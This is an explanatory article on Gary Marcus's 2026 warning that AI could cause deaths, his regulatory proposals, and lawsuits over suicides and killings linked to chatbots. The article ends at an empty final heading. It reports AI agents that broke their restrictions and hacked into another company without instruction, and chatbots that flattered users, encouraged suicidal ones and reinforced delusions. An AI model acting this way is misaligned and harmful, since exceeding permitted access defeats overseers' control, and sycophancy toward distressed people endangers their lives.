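# Gary Marcus's October 2026 warning that reckless AI could cause deaths, and his call for regulation

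## What Gary Marcus said in October 2026

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of the technology behind today's chatbots. On 5 October 2026, Fox Business published a story, tied to its programme *The Claman Countdown*, in which Marcus warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause deaths and called for more regulation. Six days earlier, six AI companies had signed a voluntary safety agreement with the administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Marcus thought such voluntary measures were not enough.

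Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, attributed three claims to Marcus: that AI will lead to loss of human life, that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks are insufficient, and that the White House's "self-policing approach" leaves infrastructure vulnerable. The infrastructure claim comes from Fox's social media summary. The headline puts "reckless" in quotation marks, which by newspaper convention means the word is Marcus's own. A search found no transcript or clip, so the rest is best read as Fox's paraphrase. The broadcast date is also uncertain, since it can't be determined from when Fox posted the story (2:54 p.m. Eastern time) or last updated it (7:03 p.m.).

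### "Could" and "will"

Fox wrote in its headline that the technology "could" lead to deaths, and in its summary that it "will." The difference may just reflect an editor's caution, but anyone checking the warning has to choose which claim to test, because the two require different evidence.

Saying that AI "could" cause deaths means only that it is possible. One plausible way for an AI system to cause a death is enough to establish that, and years without such a death would not refute it. The claim is consistent with a probability of 1% or 99%. Saying that AI "will" cause deaths is a forecast that implies near certainty, but without a deadline it can't be proven wrong because it could still come true. Testing it would require a date, a kind of death, and a standard for when AI counts as the cause. Fox reported none of these.

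Whether Marcus's claim was a forecast depends mostly on the kind of death he meant. By October 2026, families had already gone to court over deaths they blamed on chatbots. If those deaths count, and if the families are right about the cause, then AI had already caused deaths when Fox published his statement that it "will". If Marcus meant deaths from a failed power grid or a crippled hospital network, the claim was still a forecast.

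The claim that "AI will cost lives" can also be almost certainly true yet of little use to a regulator, because even a tiny risk per user can add up to several deaths when a product has enough users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion people use chatbots and that the chance of a chatbot contributing to any one user's death in a given year is one in a hundred million, far below the risk of driving. We would still expect ten deaths a year and, if the deaths are independent, only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a year with none. A regulator would want to know how many deaths there are, how many of them a rule could have prevented and at what cost, and how they compare with the lives that AI saves, for instance through earlier diagnosis.

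The deaths mentioned in the Fox story are very unlikely to refer to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. On 9 September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), Marcus wrote that he does not worry much about extinction. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. It is harder to tell whether he had in mind scattered deaths or catastrophic risk (harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, that humanity survives). In the first essay he also wrote that the leading AI companies "are already causing harm" and that "things could conceivably get much worse", so the likeliest reading seems to be that he is confident of some deaths and worried about many.

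### Which frameworks, and not enough for what

Fox referred to White House "frameworks" without naming any. The accord is an obvious candidate. Another is a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risk of the most capable models. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 4 August that this framework was finished and that the White House was meeting AI companies to discuss it. Marcus may have meant either, or the administration's approach as a whole.

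President Trump had called for "tremendous self-regulation" on 29 September, after meeting the heads of the AI companies, according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). Marcus appeared on public television the same day, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The phrase "not enough" comes from that interview, not the one on Fox, but both broadcasters reported his objection to self-regulation within a week, so it is the best attested of the three claims.

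According to PBS News, Trump argued that AI is transforming the economy and that the United States must not lose its lead over China. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a rule that slows American companies but not Chinese ones might shift the danger elsewhere without reducing it. But competition with China can also be a reason to avoid a loose approach. According to Gioino, Senate Democrats claimed that the administration's lack of clarity was driving American companies to cheaper Chinese AI. Neither side's point settles whether voluntary rules prevent deaths, so someone could accept everything Trump said about China and still agree with Marcus that the rules leave people unprotected.

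The strength of Marcus's objection depends on which deaths are at issue. The August framework dealt with cybersecurity, so it did nothing for people harmed by conversations with chatbots, and for deaths of that kind he is right almost by definition. The framework did address attacks on infrastructure, but a company might still release a profitable product after a bad test result if no law prevented it. That concern is reasonable, though it is a prediction about how companies behave. Even if voluntary rules fail, binding ones may fail too, because a regulator can test for the wrong thing or lack the staff to test at all. Anyone arguing for regulation has to answer that objection separately.

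Fox did not report which infrastructure Marcus thought vulnerable, but he later used the term broadly. On 22 October, in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, he published a post about AI agents attacking American banks under the line "Who knows what piece of infrastructure might be attacked next." If banks count as infrastructure, an attack on infrastructure need not endanger anyone's life, because an attack on a bank takes money or stops payments. An attack on a hospital or a water plant could lead more directly to deaths. Marcus's warning about infrastructure therefore supports his warning about deaths only for attacks that could plausibly kill people.

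Marcus made at least four broadcast appearances in five weeks, including the Fox interview. On 31 August he had discussed misbehaving AI agents in PBS News' *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026). On 15 September the BBC played him clips of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asking for trust, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang offering reassurance, and Senator Bernie Sanders calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) that none of the three had seemed credible.

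Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that, in the week of the Fox story, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". By then, calling for more regulation was not unusual in either party, although there was little agreement on what the regulation should be.

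### Marcus's background

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, where he studied cognitive neuroscience and how children acquire language. According to GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, he has challenged mainstream AI for decades and anticipated many of its current limitations. He also founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, as Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) recounts. His books include *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with Ernest Davis, and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), and in 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Altman. He told Tech Policy Press that his work had long been only about the science, but that he had grown more interested in the politics and the people behind it. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for the computing magazine *Communications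 of the ACM*, Hoffmann introduced him as one of the best-known skeptics of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Marcus argued there that the technology had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Models have improved a great deal since, and it is fair to hold his record of forecasting capabilities against him. That record is less relevant to the Fox claims, which concern harm and law. He is a well-informed critic on those subjects, but he has no specialist training in public health, computer security or regulation.

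### Models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The software splits text into words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every piece that might follow. After "The patient should take two", it might give a high probability to "tablets", a lower one to "doses" and almost none to "bicycles". The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next becomes more probable. This procedure does not check whether two tablets is the right dose.

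In a conversation for the World Science Festival, Marcus said that large language models (LLMs) "build an approximation of how people use words". That is a fair description of the first stage of training. Companies then train the models further by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that a computer can check, and much of current models' ability to write working software comes from this later stage. Marcus's complaint is mostly about reliability, or how consistently a system does what it should, rather than the best it can do. In an interview with GZERO Media that predates the current models, he called LLMs perhaps the most versatile AI technique ever developed and the least reliable ever to go mainstream.

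A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them. Last year's frontier model may be a cheap model this year. Most frontier models stay on their makers' computers and customers use them over the internet, so the maker can watch for misuse or withdraw the product. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, and its maker cannot recall it.

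An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps with little human input. A person gives it a goal, and the model writes a command, such as one to run code or open a website. Other software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only if a person acts on it. When Brangham and Norris introduced the August interview on PBS, they described hundreds of OpenAI's agents that had broken their restrictions and hacked into another company without being instructed to.

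### Review before release and liability after harm

Self-regulation means companies set and check their own safety rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. A voluntary agreement with a government adds publicity and perhaps some outside testing, but still carries no legal penalty. Most proposals to go further rely on pre-release review, liability, or both.

Marcus has long favoured pre-release review, in which a model must pass a check by a regulator or outside body before its maker may release it. In GZERO Media's *GZERO World Clips* he compared this to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines, and said that anyone deploying AI on a wide scale should have to "make a safety case", which is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden of proof falls on the company, and if it cannot make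 the argument, the product stays off the market. This matters most for open-weight models, because their makers cannot withdraw them after release. Review delays good products as well as bad ones, and it is only as good as its tests. A general-purpose model is harder to test than a drug, which has a fairly definite use and dose, because people use the model for thousands of things that no reviewer thought of.

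Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm after it happens, usually by paying damages. It doesn't depend on a regulator foreseeing the danger, because the prospect of paying gives the company its own reason to be careful. A precaution that costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. A company that would have to pay for the whole disaster will want to take it, but one that expects to pay nothing has no financial reason to, apart from its reputation. If a company would go bankrupt after paying the first $500 million, the precaution saves it only $5 million on average, so the company will skip it even under a strict liability law.

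Liability suits harms that a company can afford to pay for and that a court can trace to its product. If someone dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the company may be able to pay, but the court may be unable to trace the death to the chatbot because so much else in the person's life could have contributed. If someone uses a downloaded model to attack a power grid, the damage could easily be both more than the company can pay and too hard to trace to its model.

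## Marcus's case for an AI regulator, 2023 to 2025

Marcus turned from science to policy in February 2023, after Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. During a long exchange with the journalist Kevin Roose, the chatbot, which Microsoft staff called Sydney, produced declarations of love and advice to get a divorce. Microsoft had quickly withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 when it began producing racist messages, but it kept the Bing chatbot on the market. Marcus told senators in May that this had been a "wake up call", according to *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023).

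Within weeks, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, outlined a policy in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* They wanted governments to let research continue but stop companies from releasing chatbots to hundreds of millions of people until someone had shown that the products were safe. They modeled this on drug trials, which begin with a few patients and add more as the evidence improves.

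### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Marcus then signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the labs to spend that time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the labs would not stop, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

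Marcus did not help draft the letter. He wondered how anyone could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" when OpenAI had not published the model's design or training data. He signed because he supported the letter's spirit of proceeding carefully until people better understood the risks and benefits. His most immediate worry was misinformation. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he predicted that fake news stories would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". That forecast looks overstated. Fakes circulated, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, but there is little evidence that they changed the result.

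Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told Marketplace that she agreed with some of the letter's policy ideas but that its language was "unhinged AI hype". In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus accepted that the letter was overexcited. But he complained that many critics had attacked its sponsor or Elon Musk, who also signed, and that most had proposed no alternative.

The letter posed a harder problem for Marcus because it concerned training, whereas his own proposal concerned release. When Senator Josh Hawley pressed him on this in May, he replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and that any moratorium should cover deployment. He also conceded that a pause was not realistic, and The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter had failed to stop work on the largest systems. A rule about release is easier to enforce than one about training because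 a regulator can easily see a product launch. But it does nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally or that someone steals.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on 30 May, contained a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but Marcus did not. He told an interviewer, in a story carried by the Taipei Times, that extinction did not worry him much "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried instead that companies were building systems they could not control very well, which could be dangerous without being existential. He also asked why anyone who believed in the existential risk was working on the technology.

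Marcus did not rule out disaster on a very large scale. In the same interview he imagined someone using AI to manipulate markets, the United States blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. On his own podcast, in Aventine's *The Race to Control AI*, he said that AI "could conceivably wipe humanity out altogether". In 2023 he seems to have thought extinction was possible but too speculative for a government to base its priorities on.

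### What he told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. He described a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, widespread deployment, too little regulation and inherently unreliable systems. Each makes the others worse. An error that is harmless in a laboratory matters once 100 million people use the product, and without regulation only the company's own caution can prevent its release.

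Most of the harms he foresaw involved falsehood and manipulation. He expected outsiders to use AI to sway elections, insiders to use it to manipulate markets, and chatbots to shift people's opinions without their noticing. He cited a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and pointed to a nonexistent Washington Post article. He also thought AI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps over decades.

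Deaths were a small part of his case. He mentioned bad medical advice, people using chatbots as therapists, and a recent suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a role. He also told the senators about AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could write code and use the internet. He said it frightened him, and that an outside agency should have to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a product. Early agents were too clumsy to do much damage, but this warning has probably held up best of those he gave that day, given the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

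### The remedies

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Marcus named a safety review before widespread deployment, an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public money for research into more trustworthy AI. He gave a longer list on 13 June, when he answered the senators' follow-up questions. Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, asked for:

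- a national AI agency to watch for risks and opportunities, coordinate existing agencies and find gaps in the law
- a global agency to coordinate policy between countries
- an FDA-style review of large-scale releases
- audits after release, which companies would have to accept, for problems such as bias and medical misinformation
- licences for AI systems and watermarks (hidden signals in what a system produces), so that investigators could trace harm to its source
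- far more disclosure of how systems work and what data their makers trained them on
- access for independent scientists, so that they could look for risks and ways to reduce them
- research funding for AI that could reason about human values.

He also wanted companies held responsible for harm they cause indirectly, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots. He saw no way to guarantee that a chatbot would be safe for teenagers, and he thought an age limit was worth considering.

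Some of these measures would work better than others. A watermark helps an investigator only if the maker adds it and nobody removes it, and a person running an open-weight model can often switch it off. Disclosure and access for scientists cost less and seem useful whatever else a government does, because without them a regulator has to rely on the company's account of its own product.

Marcus wanted the national agency to have cabinet rank. He suggested starting from the FDA's organisation chart, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks, such as cybercrime. The agency would be useful in cases that fall between existing agencies. For example, if a chatbot sold as a homework helper started giving psychiatric advice, regulators of medicine, consumer protection and education might each leave the case to another. The new agency would decide who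 should act, and would act itself if nobody else had the power.

His plans for the international body were vaguer. In the hearing he suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Altman preferred the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A laboratory can study models and publish its findings, but it takes an inspectorate backed by a treaty to demand entry to a company's premises. Marcus said that how to give such a body its authority was above his pay grade. He argued that companies would benefit from common rules, because they might otherwise have to train separate models for some 190 countries.

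### One chatbot under review

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose chatbot and wants to offer it to 100 million people. The stages below follow Marcus's testimony and written replies, but he left the details open, and the figures are invented.

The company starts with a research release to 5,000 volunteers, for which it only has to register. To go further, it must submit a safety case. In Marcus's view, the safety case also had to show why the benefits outweigh the risks. It must cover, among other dangers, the risk that the chatbot might encourage a suicidal person. The company has run 3,000 simulated conversations with distressed users, and the chatbot did not give a dangerous reply in any of them.

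Outside experts would then examine the evidence and point out that the failure rate could be above zero even though 3,000 tests produced no failures. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which here is one in 1,000. If 1% of the 100 million users have such a conversation each month, the evidence would allow for as many as 1,000 dangerous replies in those million conversations. The company would need 300,000 tests without a failure to lower that ceiling to ten. The experts might also doubt that short, scripted tests can stand in for conversations that go on for months, and they could demand more data.

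The regulator can now refuse, approve or approve with conditions. A limited release looks attractive, because with a million users the same failure rate would produce at most ten dangerous replies a month. Marcus proposed something similar at the hearing, saying that releasing a product to a million or 10 million people first might expose its problems in time. So the regulator allows a million adult users and requires the chatbot to direct anyone in distress to a crisis line. The regulator should also consider the people the chatbot would help, such as those who can't get a therapist, because they would go without that help during any delay.

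After release, auditors check samples of conversations and the company reports failures. Suppose users have 60,000 risky conversations in six months, and auditors check them all and find no dangerous replies. The ceiling on the rate of dangerous replies falls to one in 20,000, or 50 a month at full scale, if later users resemble the early ones. Statistics can't determine whether 50 is acceptable, so someone still has to decide. If the auditors find a cluster of dangerous replies, the agency orders the company to withdraw the chatbot.

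Two difficulties remain even if everyone acts in good faith. A company may change its chatbot every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after approval, and Marcus did not tell the senators how large a change should trigger a new review. Thorough monitoring also requires people or software to read users' most private conversations.

### Objections and replies

Hawley objected that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. Marcus had already raised this danger, warning of rules that amount to "greenwashing" and burden small companies so heavily that only the big ones survive. His main safeguard was to include independent scientists in the process, so that the regulator would not depend on the companies for expertise. This helps only if the scientists have funding and access that the companies don't control. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing,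 warned that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked enough scientific expertise.

Marcus had a stronger answer to the charge that an agency would be too slow. Nobody thought Congress could write a law for every new model, and he told Hawley, who preferred lawsuits, that litigation could take a decade. In 2024 he asked Tech Policy Press to imagine senators poring over the charts to decide whether Wegovy, a weight-loss drug, was safe. An agency with specialists would be quicker, though it might still be much slower than the companies. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do much of the regulating if Congress wrote rules for particular uses of AI. Marcus called the existing arrangement "muddling through" and gave the example of defamation, where intent usually matters and a machine has none.

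Marcus answered concerns about small firms and open research by proposing light registration for small releases. He and Altman agreed that the burden should fall mainly on the largest companies, but Marcus mostly talked about the number of users, while Altman suggested licensing models above a threshold of computing power or, preferably, dangerous capability. A threshold based on users suits harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice, but works badly for hacking, where one user may be enough. AutoGPT, Marcus's own example of software that frightened him, was an open-source project that other people had built on OpenAI's technology, so a rule that spared small open projects might have spared it too. A workable scheme would probably need both kinds of threshold.

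According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans argued that slowing AI makes little sense if a release is reversible, because society can learn about the harms from real use and then fix or withdraw the product. Staged release meets much of this objection, since it allows that learning while limiting the number of people exposed. Gans's argument is weakest for deaths, because withdrawing a product does not reverse them.

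Blumenthal worried that foreign rivals would not wait. Marcus answered that research could continue at full speed while regulators held back only the largest releases. His reply is fair on scientific progress but less so on funding, because companies pay for research partly with product revenue.

### *Taming Silicon Valley* and the loss of faith in Congress

The day after the hearing, Marcus was hopeful. In Bloomberg's *AI Leader Sees a Rare Chance in Congress for Wins on Regulation* (2023), he praised the Senate's bipartisan approach. He had lost that hope by the time he finished *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published on 17 September 2024. In *We can’t trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, Marcus said he had written the book "in rage and in fear" because he thought Washington was too beholden to Silicon Valley to stand up to it.

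The book's central complaint is that AI companies collect the revenue while other people suffer the harm from fraud, fake nude images and misinformation. Marcus compared the companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up. He told Tech Policy Press that he had tried to keep his list of policies short but ended up with about 11. They include transparency about training data, tests of risks and benefits before wide release, tax incentives for socially useful AI, and government research into alternatives to today's models. Marcus also called for a binding international treaty in the book, according to DataEthics.

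He still thought an agency was the best thing Congress could create, but he no longer expected Congress to create one soon. A new agency would take jurisdiction from existing ones, and he recalled how hard it had been to set up the Department of Homeland Security. He appealed to the public instead, suggesting that people boycott generative AI until companies paid artists and fixed problems such as discrimination. He admitted he was not very optimistic about this either.

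Some reviewers disliked the book. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, the Washington Free Beacon's reviewer credited Marcus with noble intentions but thought he made one-sided and unsupported assertions too readily. Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, argued that the regulations Marcus proposed would in practice further disenfranchise ordinary people.

### Federal action to the end of 2025

His pessimism about Congress was largely justified. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in September 2023, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Their subcommittee was still taking evidence on the day the book came out, from witnesses including a former OpenAI employee (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). At the end of 2025, an American company could still release a general-purpose chatbot to 100 million people without showing a federal regulator any evidence that it was safe.

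The executive branch did more, but little of it lasted. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. In October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government, and the Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute. Neither step gave anyone the power to block a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 but had not ratified it by the end of 2025.

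The industry's position had also changed. In 2023, Altman told senators that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Congress acted on one harm Marcus had named. In 2024 he complained that teenage girls had no clear legal protection against fake nude images. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required online platforms to remove them on request.

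The other major effort in Congress was a clause in a House-passed budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. A bipartisan group of California legislators urged Congress to strike the clause, according to a related story listed beside IVN's *Gary Marcus on AI Regulation*, and in July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

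## Deaths linked to AI products, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, dozens of people had sued AI companies over deaths and psychological harm, but apparently no court had yet decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a death. Most of what the public knows comes from complaints, in which lawyers quote the parts of the chat logs that help their clients, and from the companies' replies.

### The Belgian man and Sewell Setzer

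The suicide that Marcus mentioned to senators in May 2023 was probably that of a Belgian man in his thirties. His widow told his story anonymously in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). He had become very anxious about the climate and talked intensively for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot from the start-up Chai Research. The newspaper's journalists reviewed the chat logs. According to The Markup (2023), he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet, and the chatbot's replies encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death "a grave precedent" (Belga News Agency, *'We will live as one in heaven'*).

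His widow was convinced he would have lived without Eliza. She may be right, but it is hard to know, because The Brussels Times reported that the first signs of trouble had appeared about two years earlier. Chai's founders told Vice they had since added a crisis message. One of them said the makers of the underlying open-source model were not to blame, because Chai itself had tuned the chatbot to be more emotional and engaging. The case does not seem to have reached a court.

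Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Setzer had sexualised conversations with a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia alleged that the conversations caused his mental decline and death. Garcia (2025) later told senators that the companies had given chatbots a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

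Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and that a contrary ruling could have a "chilling effect" on the industry, according to the Free Speech Center. FIRE, a civil-liberties group, took the company's side in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, pointing out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. That is a serious argument, since few people would want a novelist held liable for a reader's suicide. The comparison is weaker when a chatbot replies privately to one person's signs of distress.

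In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026, before any higher court had ruled on the question, the companies agreed to settle. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The terms were not public, and the companies admitted no liability in the filings. A settlement is weak evidence about cause, because a company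 may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm.

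OpenAI published a blog post that day about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer in November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The last point is the weakest, since a safeguard that a distressed teenager can get around may itself be part of the defect. The other two are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the death and need an answer.

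Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The central allegation, Fortune (2025) reported, was that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too eager to please. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

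In February 2026 a judge combined Raine and 11 other suits into one proceeding, under San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for them in August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional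 intimacy ahead of safety, are defects.

In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the exchanges led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family's lawyers, at Tech Justice Law (2026), say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, so a defense based on the user's history may be harder to make in this case. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so the last exchanges probably involved a later model. If so, a court that accepts the family's account would have some reason to think the problem continued after GPT-4o, the model that most of the earlier suits blame.

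Neither kind of history settles the matter, because a person already at risk may be easier for a chatbot to push further, and a teenager with no recorded problems may have hidden them. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is easier to prove than sole cause. A family can therefore win even if much else contributed to the death. Anyone counting "deaths caused by AI" would have to decide whether to count such a death as one or as a fraction of one.

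Other suits concern bad medical advice, a problem Marcus also raised in 2023. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. It may be easier to establish what caused a death in such a case, because doctors can say with some confidence what stopping a drug does.

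### Suits over killings

Several lawsuits concern people who killed others. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish whether the allegations are true.

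That same month, families of people killed or hurt in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had banned the account in June 2025 but judged then that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police. This is perhaps the strongest of the claims about violence, because the company apparently had a warning about a particular person. It concerns how OpenAI's staff handled that warning, and only partly what the chatbot wrote.

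OpenAI faces similar suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. The company responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's lawyers also say that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It is hard to see how the chatbot made the difference if the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, but that argument fails if the chatbot encouraged him, as one plaintiff alleges. Such negligence and wrongful-death claims are likely to depend on causation and the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

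### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named CEO Sam Altman as a defendant. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press (*Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026). It wants damages and an end to practices it calls deceptive. Prosecutors are also running a separate criminal investigation, which they opened after reading the Florida State gunman's chats, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

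Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, highlighted the 2025 suicide of Joshua Enneking. He said ChatGPT had affirmed Enneking's lack of self-worth and that OpenAI never alerted the authorities to his plans, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). But Florida is suing under consumer protection law, so it mainly has to show that OpenAI misled people about safety, and it could win without proving that ChatGPT caused Enneking's death or anyone else's.

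In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction that would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such restraint. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

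Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints contain large identical passages because the states share the same lawyers. The complaints should therefore count as one set of allegations filed eight times. The states accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of keeping people hooked.

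### Flattery and long conversations

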